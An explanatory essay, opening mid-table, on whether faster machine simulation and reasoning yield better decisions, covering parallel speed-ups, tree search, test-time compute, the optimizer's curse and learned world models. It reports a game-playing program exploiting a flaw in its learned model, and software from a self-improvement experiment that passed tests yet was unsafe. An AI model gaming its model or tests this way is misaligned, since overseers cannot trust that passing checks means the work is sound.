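| Weather, with a learned model | Google's WeatherNext 2, 2025 | 1 specialised AI chip | One 15-day forecast in under a minute |
| Interactive video, with a learned model | Google DeepMind's Genie 3, 2025 | Undisclosed | 24 frames a second |
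| Reasoning in words | Typical frontier language models, 2026 | Data-centre AI chips | Roughly 50–150 tokens a second for one user |
| Reasoning in words | OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, February 2026 | Cerebras chips the size of a dinner plate | Over 1,000 tokens a second |

Game positions are the easiest outcomes to simulate, because the rules of the game are an exact world model and a position takes up very little memory. The rates at which players examine them are also the hardest to compare, because even two programs can do different amounts of computation per position. In a 1,000-game chess match, the conventional program Stockfish examined a thousand times as many positions as AlphaZero, a version of AlphaGo Zero that learned chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero still won 155 games and lost only 6, because it judged each position better.

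Engineers train robots in software that calculates how bodies move and collide, because real robots are slow and break. To teach a robot hand to turn a block, OpenAI simulated about a hundred years of practice in 50 hours, which is about 17,500 times faster than real time. The work was spread across 6,144 processor cores, each running only about three times faster than a real hand, so nearly all the speedup came from running simulations in parallel. In 2021, researchers at ETH Zurich and Nvidia ran the whole process on a single graphics processor, simulating about 4,000 four-legged robots at once and teaching them to walk on flat ground in under four minutes.

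Advertised simulator speeds can overstate performance on realistic tasks. In December 2024, Genesis's developers advertised that their simulator could run a robot arm at 43 million steps a second on one consumer graphics card, or about 430,000 times real time. Another roboticist pointed out that the arm stayed nearly still for most of that test, and more realistic tasks ran much more slowly.

A **learned world model** is a neural network trained on data to predict what comes next. It is useful where nobody can write down the rules, or where following them exactly takes too long. WeatherNext 2 simulates 15 days of weather more than 20,000 times faster than real time, and it can produce hundreds of different forecasts from one starting point. This is close to what people mean by a machine considering many futures, but it covers only weather, which has decades of good records. Genie 3 generates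 a scene that a user can walk around in, at about real-time speed. When Google DeepMind announced it, it could keep scenes consistent for only a few minutes.

**Chains of reasoning.** A language model can think about almost anything people can put into words. Of the four kinds of simulation, this is the closest to human deliberation and by far the slowest. The model writes in *tokens*, pieces of text that average about three-quarters of an English word. If it needs 200 tokens to think through one option and its likely consequences, and produces 100 tokens a second, it considers one option every two seconds, which is not obviously faster than a person.

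Running more chains at once multiplies that rate. In January 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.5, which can split a job among up to 100 copies of itself. Companies serve many thousands of users from the same model, so the number of chains depends mainly on how many chips someone will pay for. But Jiang and colleagues found that language models often gave similar answers, so a thousand chains usually cover far fewer than a thousand different outcomes.

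### Neurons and chips

In 2002, Yudkowsky compared a neuron's 200 firings a second with a chip's two billion steps a second. Some people conclude from these speeds that machines would think ten million times faster than humans. Yudkowsky did not, and he warned that a real AI is no more a computer program than a person is a cell.

One problem is that a chip's tick and a neuron's firing involve different amounts of computation. In one tick, a single circuit on a chip might multiply two numbers. A neuron combines signals from thousands of others before it fires, and billions of neurons do this at the same time. A person recognises an object in about half a second, which leaves time for at most 100 firings in a row, so the brain must do most of its processing in parallel.

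The ratio is very different if we count all the work a brain or chip does at once. The brain has about 10¹⁴ connections between neurons, and Zheng and Meister note that neurons in the cortex typically fire a few times a second, so the brain sends a few hundred trillion signals a second. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, performs about a thousand trillion simple calculations a second. If one signal is worth one calculation, a single chip does a few times as much work as a brain.

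Nobody knows whether one signal is equivalent to one calculation. Sotala cites estimates of the computing power needed to run a mind that range from about 10¹¹ calculations a second, for a design that needn't copy the brain, to 10²⁵, for a detailed copy of a human brain. An H100 would run the first mind 10,000 times faster than needed and the second ten billion times slower. These estimates are too far apart to show how fast a machine would think.

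Working systems give a better idea. A large language model passes signals through its layers one after another to produce each token. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, so at 100 tokens a second it would go through 12,600 layers in sequence each second, about 60 times the top firing rate of a neuron. Passing through a layer and firing a neuron are still unlike steps, but this ratio is far below ten million. A chip running at two billion ticks a second goes through 20 million ticks per token, partly because each token requires a huge number of calculations and partly because moving weights from memory takes time.

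### How fast models think compared with people

Comparing a model's words with a person's words is fairer. At 100 tokens a second, a model writes about 75 words a second. The recommended rate for a spoken presentation is 160 words a minute, so the model is about 28 times faster than a speaker. At 1,000 tokens a second, it is about 280 times faster.

Much human thinking isn't in full sentences, however. In 1990 the psychologist Rodney Korba had people solve short verbal problems in their heads, report the fragments of inner speech they had used, and expand them into full sentences. The full sentences came to more than 4,000 words per minute of thinking, or about 90 tokens a second, which is close to the speed of a typical language model. People's reports of their own thoughts are unreliable, so the result can't support a precise ratio between human and model speeds. It suggests, though, that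 a model writing out every step loses much of its apparent speed advantage over a person who skips most of them.

The most useful way to compare people and machines is by how long they take to do the same job. In 2024 METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gave AI agents and human experts the same machine-learning research tasks. With two hours each, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With 32 hours, the experts scored twice as high as the agents. Models have improved greatly since then, and the point at which people overtake them has surely moved. But a model's speed relative to people still depends on the task. It can be far faster on short work but slower on long work, or unable to finish it.

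The figure is larger for AIDE², the system that rewrote a research agent. In eight days it produced a better agent than engineers had developed in two years, about 90 times faster by the calendar. The true ratio is smaller, because the engineers had other work to do and also built both the agent that did the rewriting and the tests used to judge the results. These comparisons suggest that current models range from no faster than a person to a few hundred times faster, depending on what one counts.

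### What a thousand processors can do

If machines owe most of their advantage to parallel speed, it matters how much of a job they can split up. Under Amdahl's law, the part that has to run on one processor soon takes up most of the time. If 1,000 processors can share 95 percent of a job, the speed-up is

1 / (0.05 + 0.95/1,000) = 1 / 0.05095 ≈ 19.6

If 95 percent of a job can be split among processors, 1,000 processors run it only about 20 times faster than one. If the job took 100 hours on one processor, the part that can't be split still takes 5 hours, and the other 95 hours shrink to about 6 minutes. Even a million processors would take about 5 hours. Raising the share that can be split to 99 percent would help much more, because 1,000 processors would then run the job about 91 times faster than one.

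Real systems show losses of this kind. Deep Blue's designers estimated that its 480 chips did only 8 to 12 percent of the useful work of 480 perfectly coordinated chips, or about as much as 40 to 60 would do. A chess program skips moves once it has found a better one, but chips working side by side start on some moves before they have the result that would have let a single chip skip them. The raw count of positions therefore overstates Deep Blue's useful work.

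Groups of language models have the same trouble. Moonshot AI reported that Kimi K2.5 finished jobs up to 4.5 times faster with as many as 100 copies than with one. By Amdahl's law, a speed-up of 4.5 from 100 copies means only about 79 percent of the job could be split. In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 copies of Claude write a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a computer can run. They worked well in parallel until they had to compile the Linux operating system. Then all 16 ran into the same bug and overwrote each other's fixes. They made progress again only after Carlini gave each copy a different part of the problem.

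The law also applies to a faster mind that has to wait for outside events. If a programmer spends half of a job thinking and half waiting for tests to run, a machine that thinks 100 times faster will finish only about twice as fast, unless the tests speed up too.

In 1988 the computer scientist John Gustafson replied that Amdahl's law assumes a fixed job, whereas people with more processors usually take on a bigger one. As Sotala summarises the point, the part that can be split grows as data is added, while the serial part stays the same. Gustafson therefore held the time fixed and asked how much more work gets done:

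scaled speed-up = (1 − *f*) + *f* × *n*

Here *n* is the number of processors, and *f* is the share of its running time that the parallel machine spends on work it can split among them. If that share is 95 percent on 1,000 processors, the machine does about 950 times as much work as one processor could in the same time. The two formulas don't conflict, because one gives how much sooner the machine solves the same problem and the other gives how much larger a problem it can solve in the same time.

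Gustafson's argument often applies to simulation. WeatherNext 2's forecasts don't depend on one another, so 100 chips can produce about 100 times as many in the same time. A machine with more processors can therefore simulate many more outcomes before a deadline, even if it can't follow any one of them further into the future.

Looking further ahead takes far more computing than considering more possibilities side by side, because each extra step multiplies the number of positions. With 35 legal moves per position, a chess program that skips every position it safely can still examines about six times as many positions for each additional move by either side. Examining a thousand times as many positions would therefore let it look about four moves further ahead, two for each player, since 6⁴ is 1,296. The players van Opheusden and colleagues studied looked ahead roughly four moves in total.

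## When do more simulations lead to better decisions?

A chess program that looks four moves further ahead still has to evaluate the positions it reaches. Every search uses many simulated outcomes to make one choice, and that choice depends on how well the search scores the outcomes as well as how many it examines.

### How a search chooses a move

AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess, uses a method called Monte Carlo tree search. The tree is a growing record of positions, with the current position at its root and a branch for each move. For any position, AlphaZero's neural network gives each legal move a probability, according to how promising it looks. It also estimates how the game will end, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The search then repeats four steps many times:

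1. Select: start at the root and follow the move with the highest selection score at each position, until the path leaves the tree.
2. Expand: add the new position to the tree.
3. Evaluate: use the network to estimate how the game will end from there. (Older programs played random moves to the end instead, hence the name of a town with a casino.)
4. Update: go back along the path, adding one to each move's visit count and including the new estimate in its average.

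The selection score of a move is

score = Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the move's average result so far, P is the network's probability for it, n is how many times the search has tried it, and N is how many times the search has tried any move from that position. The constant c sets how much the search explores. Suppose c is 1 and N is 100.

| Move | Visits (n) | Average result (Q) | Probability (P) | Score |
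|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 0.50 | 0.6 | 0.57 |
| B | 19 | 0.30 | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| C | 1 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.60 |

The search tries C next because it has hardly examined C, even though A looks much better. If C does no better the second time, its score falls below B's and the search goes back to A. When time runs out, AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits.

The formula also shows how long a search can take to leave a mental rut. Suppose the network gives an untried move a probability of 1 in 1,000, and the favourite looks 0.5 better. The search first tries the move when 0.001 × √N reaches about 0.5, which takes 250,000 simulations, or about three seconds at AlphaZero's speed. At a probability of 1 in 10,000, it takes 25 million simulations, or about five minutes. Trying the move helps only if the network evaluates the resulting positions correctly. KataGo misjudged its rings, so searching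 ten million steps a move did not save them.

### Better judgement against more positions

Before AlphaZero beat Stockfish in a 1,000-game match, the two played 100 games at a minute a move. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) report in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that AlphaZero won 28 of these games, drew 72 and lost none, while examining roughly a thousandth as many positions as Stockfish. AlphaZero also gained more from extra thinking time than Stockfish did.

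Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging helps. Stockfish's search assumed that each side would pick its best move, so the score of the position at the end of the best line became the score of the whole line. If the program had badly overrated that position, the error reached the root unchanged. AlphaZero averages over all the positions it has examined below a move. If it scores one position in 100 as a certain win (1) when it is really level (0), the average is wrong by only 0.01. But averaging removes only errors that differ from one position to the next. If a network misjudges every position containing a ring in the same direction, the average will be wrong too.

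AlphaZero did far more arithmetic per position than Stockfish, so the match doesn't show that it used less computing. *Learning Chess With Language Models and Transformers* (2022) mentions a debate about whether better hardware would have helped Stockfish. Stockfish's developers have since replaced its hand-written scoring with a small neural network, and the new version is stronger. The best chess programs now evaluate positions well and search quickly.

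Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much search a program can replace with judgement learned in training. Jones trained about 200 versions of AlphaZero to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board, and varied how much they searched. On a 9 by 9 board, a program with ten times as much training could search about 15 times less and still play equally well. This trade-off held until the program looked at only one position per move. Jones's explanation is that search has to solve only the position at hand, while training has to prepare the program for all of them.

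As a given program's search grew, its playing strength rose slowly at first, then quickly, and then levelled off. These results come from one simple game on small boards, and Jones cautioned that other games might behave differently.

### More attempts and longer reasoning

A language model can search more crudely by answering the same question several times and choosing among the answers. The chance of success is the chance that at least one answer is right, multiplied by the chance of choosing a right one when there is one. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured both probabilities with five inexpensive models on 350 tasks.

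One hundred of the tasks were programming problems, each with a few examples of correct input and output. The researchers had every model write three programs per problem, then applied different selection methods to the same programs.

| What the system submitted | Correct out of 500 |
|---|---|
| A single attempt | 419 |
| The program that the same model chose after reading all three | 376 |
| The same, but the first program if the model failed to choose | 437 |
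| The program that passed the most examples | 453 |
| The best possible choice from the three | 457 |

Making three attempts and choosing poorly among them gave worse results than making one attempt. Most of the loss came from models that returned no usable choice, and a simple fallback rule recovered it. Choosing by running the examples used no extra model calls and came within four solutions of the best possible result.

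The 60 mathematics problems had no examples to test answers against. Having the model judge three answers raised the average score by 4 percentage points, slightly more than a majority vote did, though that difference could be due to chance. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the best of the inexpensive models, went from 46 correct answers to 52. As with AlphaZero, better judgement helped more than extra tries. Claude Opus 5.5, a stronger model, solved 57 in one attempt, which at full prices also cost less than DeepSeek's three attempts and judging.

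Extra computing did not improve average results on tasks in which the model operated apps or a computer's command line. Actions in these tasks change the environment, so the system could compare plans but could not try several and keep the best. Many runs failed before the model produced a usable plan, so the results partly reflect how reliable the set-up was. But DeepSeek's model, which usually completed its runs, finished 78 of 160 app tasks when it worked straight through them and 55 when it stopped to review its work every two steps.

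Longer thinking also has limits. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) compared 19 models and found that accuracy rose with computing power and then levelled off, early on school mathematics and much later on competition problems. Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, report that models with large budgets sometimes abandoned correct answers. This is an association, and harder problems may cause both the long reasoning and the changed answers.

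Trying a wider variety of ideas may help when simply making more attempts doesn't. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) describes a system that solves visual puzzles by first exploring several ideas and then writing a solution. Writing more solutions from the same ideas seemed to help less and less, and exploring more ideas was a better use of computing.

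### Branching and chaos

Even a search that scores every position correctly runs into limits when it tries to look further ahead. If a player has *b* possible moves at each turn, looking one turn further multiplies the number of positions by *b*. The extra depth from a speed-up is therefore

extra turns = log(speed-up) / log(*b*)

A chess player has about 35 possible moves each turn, so a program that examines every move can search log 1,000 / log 35 ≈ 1.9 turns deeper if it runs a thousand times faster, or about one more move for each player. It can search deeper still by skipping moves it can already rule out. Suppose the program knows that one move guarantees at least a draw, then finds that the opponent has a winning reply to another move. It can drop the second move without looking at the other replies. If it always examines the best moves first, skipping moves this way roughly doubles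 the gain to about four turns, as in the last section.

Outside games, there are usually more options at each step. A negotiator, for example, has no fixed list of legal moves. If there were 1,000 sensible things to say at each point, a machine that thought 1,000 times faster could use exhaustive search to look only one remark further ahead.

Chaotic systems set a different limit. In such a system, small errors keep doubling, so a forecast becomes useless once the error in the starting measurements has grown to the size of the thing being predicted. If *T* is the doubling time,

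useful forecast = *T* × log₂(largest acceptable error / starting error)

Measuring the starting point ten times more precisely extends the forecast by log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 doubling times, however precise the measurements already were. If errors double every day and a half, that is five more days. A hundredfold improvement adds ten days and a thousandfold improvement adds 15.

In 2019 the meteorologist Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated that making the starting data ten times more precise would extend day-to-day weather forecasts by up to five days. Further improvements would add less, because errors in small features such as single storms grow faster than errors in large ones.

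A faster computer can run hundreds of forecasts from slightly different starting points, as weather services do, and count how many end in rain. This gives a better estimate of the chance of rain, which helps someone planning a harvest. But the extra computing power doesn't make the starting measurements more precise, and the forecasts still don't show which outcome will happen.

### Why the best-looking option disappoints

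If someone scores several equally good options and each score contains a random error, the highest score goes to the option with the most favorable error, so that option tends to look better than it is. James Smith and Robert Winkler of Duke University named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. If the errors follow a bell curve, the best-looking of three options is overrated by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the error, and the best-looking of ten by 1.54, according to their figures as reproduced in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019). A formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives about 3.2 for 1,000 options.

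Even when the options differ in value, the chosen option disappoints on average, because it scores at least as high as the truly best option and is worth no more. Its error, meaning its score minus its true value, is therefore at least as large as the best option's error, which averages zero.

When the options differ a lot, the problem shrinks, because the best one usually still scores highest despite the errors. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to *The Optimizer's Curse*, found that it shrinks more slowly than they had first calculated. With three options spaced one standard deviation apart, the best one scores highest 73 percent of the time, and the average disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations, not the 0.22 in the original paper. An error that all the options share does not affect the choice, since it raises or lowers every score equally.

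A choice can fall short of its score and still be a good one. To see how much extra options help, suppose that their real worth also follows a bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the scoring errors are independent. The real worth of the chosen option then averages *m* / √(1 + *e*²), where *e* is the standard deviation of the errors and *m* is the average highest value among as many random draws from that curve as there are options (1.5 for 10 options, 3.2 for 1,000 and 4.9 for a million).

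| Typical scoring error (*e*) | 10 options | 1,000 options | 1,000,000 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 3.2 | 4.9 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

A person who scores ten options perfectly does as well as a machine that scores a million with an error of 3. More options never hurt in this table, but they can when some scores are less reliable than others. Suppose a familiar plan is known to be worth 1, while each unfamiliar plan is worth 0 but is scored with an error of 1. A thinker who considers one unfamiliar plan will wrongly prefer it 16 percent of the time. With ten unfamiliar plans, this rises to 82 percent, and with 1,000 it is practically 100. If a machine considered more unfamiliar plans than a person did, it would be more likely to act on a bad one.

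Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each score toward what one expected before the analysis, with noisier scores pulled further. In the example, a thinker who knew that unfamiliar plans are usually worthless, and how unreliable their scores are, would stay with the familiar plan. Ben-Haim objects that somebody has to supply those expectations and error sizes, which may be unknown in a new situation.

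### When the simulator is wrong

Chess programs simulate with exact rules, but in most real situations a machine would have to learn its world model from data, and the model's errors accumulate as the simulation runs. If each step has a 1 percent chance of going wrong, and nothing later corrects it, a simulation of 15 steps stays right 86 percent of the time, one of 200 steps 13 percent, and one of 500 steps less than 1 percent. Real errors can build up faster because, as *Bidirectional Model-based Policy Optimization* (2020) explains, a small error leads the simulation into situations unlike any the model learned from, where its next predictions are worse.

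In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner and colleagues (2019) tested how long simulations should be when a program learns to control a simulated robot body. Simulations of 500 steps were too inaccurate to be useful. The learned model was accurate enough for 200 steps, but the program learned better from shorter simulations, and single-step simulations were surprisingly hard to beat. Their method therefore starts many short simulations from situations the program has actually encountered. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that programs using this method often learn from 5 to 20 times as much simulated experience as real experience, but still need real experience to correct the model.

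A planner makes these errors worse. Any plan that works only because of a mistake in the model looks excellent, so a thorough search will tend to find it. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber reported an example in 2018. Their program learned a model of a video game in which monsters shoot fireballs, then practised inside the model. It found a way of moving that stopped the model's monsters from ever shooting. In the model it survived for an average of 2,086 time steps out of a possible 2,100. In the real game it survived for 193, slightly fewer than a player making random moves. When the researchers made the model's predictions more random, so that the trick no longer worked reliably, the program survived for 918 steps in the model but 1,092 in the real game.

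Later systems have learned a great deal inside their own models. Dreamer, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, learns a world model from experience and then practises in imagined sequences of about 15 steps, using a learned estimate of what will happen after that. With the same settings, it did well on more than 150 tasks. It was also the first program to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch without human examples, which takes a long series of steps, from gathering wood to making an iron pickaxe. Short simulations were enough because the learned estimate accounts for what comes later, as AlphaZero's judgement of positions does. Dreamer still needed many millions of steps in the real game to learn its model.

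*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives two conditions under which practice inside a model leads to the best possible behaviour. The model has to be flexible enough to describe the world correctly, and the program has to explore widely enough to collect the relevant data. A machine confined to its own simulations could not meet the second condition.

### Simulating websites and people

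Language models can serve as world models where nobody has written rules. An agent that uses websites can't safely try every button, because some place an order or delete a file. In 2024 Yu Gu and colleagues had a language model describe what each possible click would probably do and score the descriptions before clicking. The agent did better than one that acted without simulating, but worse than one that could try actions on the real site and go back.

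Also in 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and gave each transcript to a language model, which answered survey questions as that person. The models matched people's answers 85 percent as well as people matched their own answers two weeks later. Luke Hewitt and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 survey experiments in the United States. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured effects, though it tended to overestimate their size.

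These results are good, and newer models may do better, but the results concern what people say in surveys, which is easier to predict than what they do. James Bisbee and colleagues found that simulated survey respondents gave answers close to the real average but varied less, and that small changes in the wording of the prompt changed the results. Planning often depends on the unusual reaction, such as the one customer in a hundred who will sue. A simulator that leaves out such reactions will make a risky plan look safe, no matter how many times it is run.

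### From simulation to real robots

Robotics offers a clear test of simulated practice because engineers can run the same program in the simulator and on the machine. When OpenAI taught a robot hand to turn a block, the program typically managed 50 turns in a row in simulation, the most the test allowed. On the real hand, the median was 13. The engineers had randomly varied the simulator's friction, weights, delays and other properties so that the program could not rely on any particular value. Without this variation, the median on the real hand was zero.

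As in Ha and Schmidhuber's video game, randomising works because a plan that exploits a flaw in one version of the simulator fails in the others. But it covers only the properties that the engineers thought to vary, and it makes the program more cautious than it would need to be if they knew the true values.

Measurements from the real machine can close more of the gap between simulation and reality. Elia Kaufmann and colleagues trained Swift, a racing drone, in simulation and corrected the simulator with data from real flights. Swift won 15 of its 25 races against three human champions (*Nature*, 2023). Skills learned in simulation have also transferred well to walking robots. Simulators describe rigid bodies such as legs and drones accurately, but soft materials, liquids and the fine details of touch are much harder to simulate, which is one reason robot hands have lagged behind legs.

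### What a machine has to observe

A simulation works out the consequences of its world model and starting data, but it can't add facts about the world that neither contains. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be one that lands heads 40 percent of the time or one that lands heads 60 percent of the time. A million simulated tosses that allow for both possibilities will come up heads about half the time, and the thinker will know no more about which coin it is than before. With a hundred real tosses, the thinker can identify the coin correctly about 98 percent of the time.

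Simulation can show which experiment would distinguish between two explanations, so a faster thinker might need fewer experiments than a slower one. It would still have to wait for their results, and by Amdahl's law that wait would soon take up most of the total time as its thinking sped up.

In some fields, such as chess and mathematics, there is almost nothing to observe because the answers follow from rules the machine already has. A computer program can check a formal proof step by step, so a machine can produce a million bad proofs and lose only computing time. This corresponds to the top row of the table of scoring errors, where every extra option keeps its full value.

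Software comes close, since a machine can run its programs as soon as it writes them. But tests cover only the cases somebody thought of. The permission programs in the experiment on self-improvement passed every test but became unsafe when the rules changed.

Checking predictions is slow in biology. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins very well, but it learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had determined over some fifty years. Few such records exist of what new drugs do to the whole human body. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, even though they were selected using a lot of simulation and laboratory work. A machine that simulated a thousand times as many candidates would face the optimizer's curse unless its predictions about patients also improved, which would require more data from patients.

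Politics gives a simulator even less to learn from, because a government can't hold the same election twice or try two responses to the same crisis. Many of the relevant facts are private, such as what a minister has promised to an ally. People also react to predictions about themselves. If depositors hear that a simulation shows a bank failing, they may withdraw their money and make it fail, so a correct simulation would have to include their reaction to its result.
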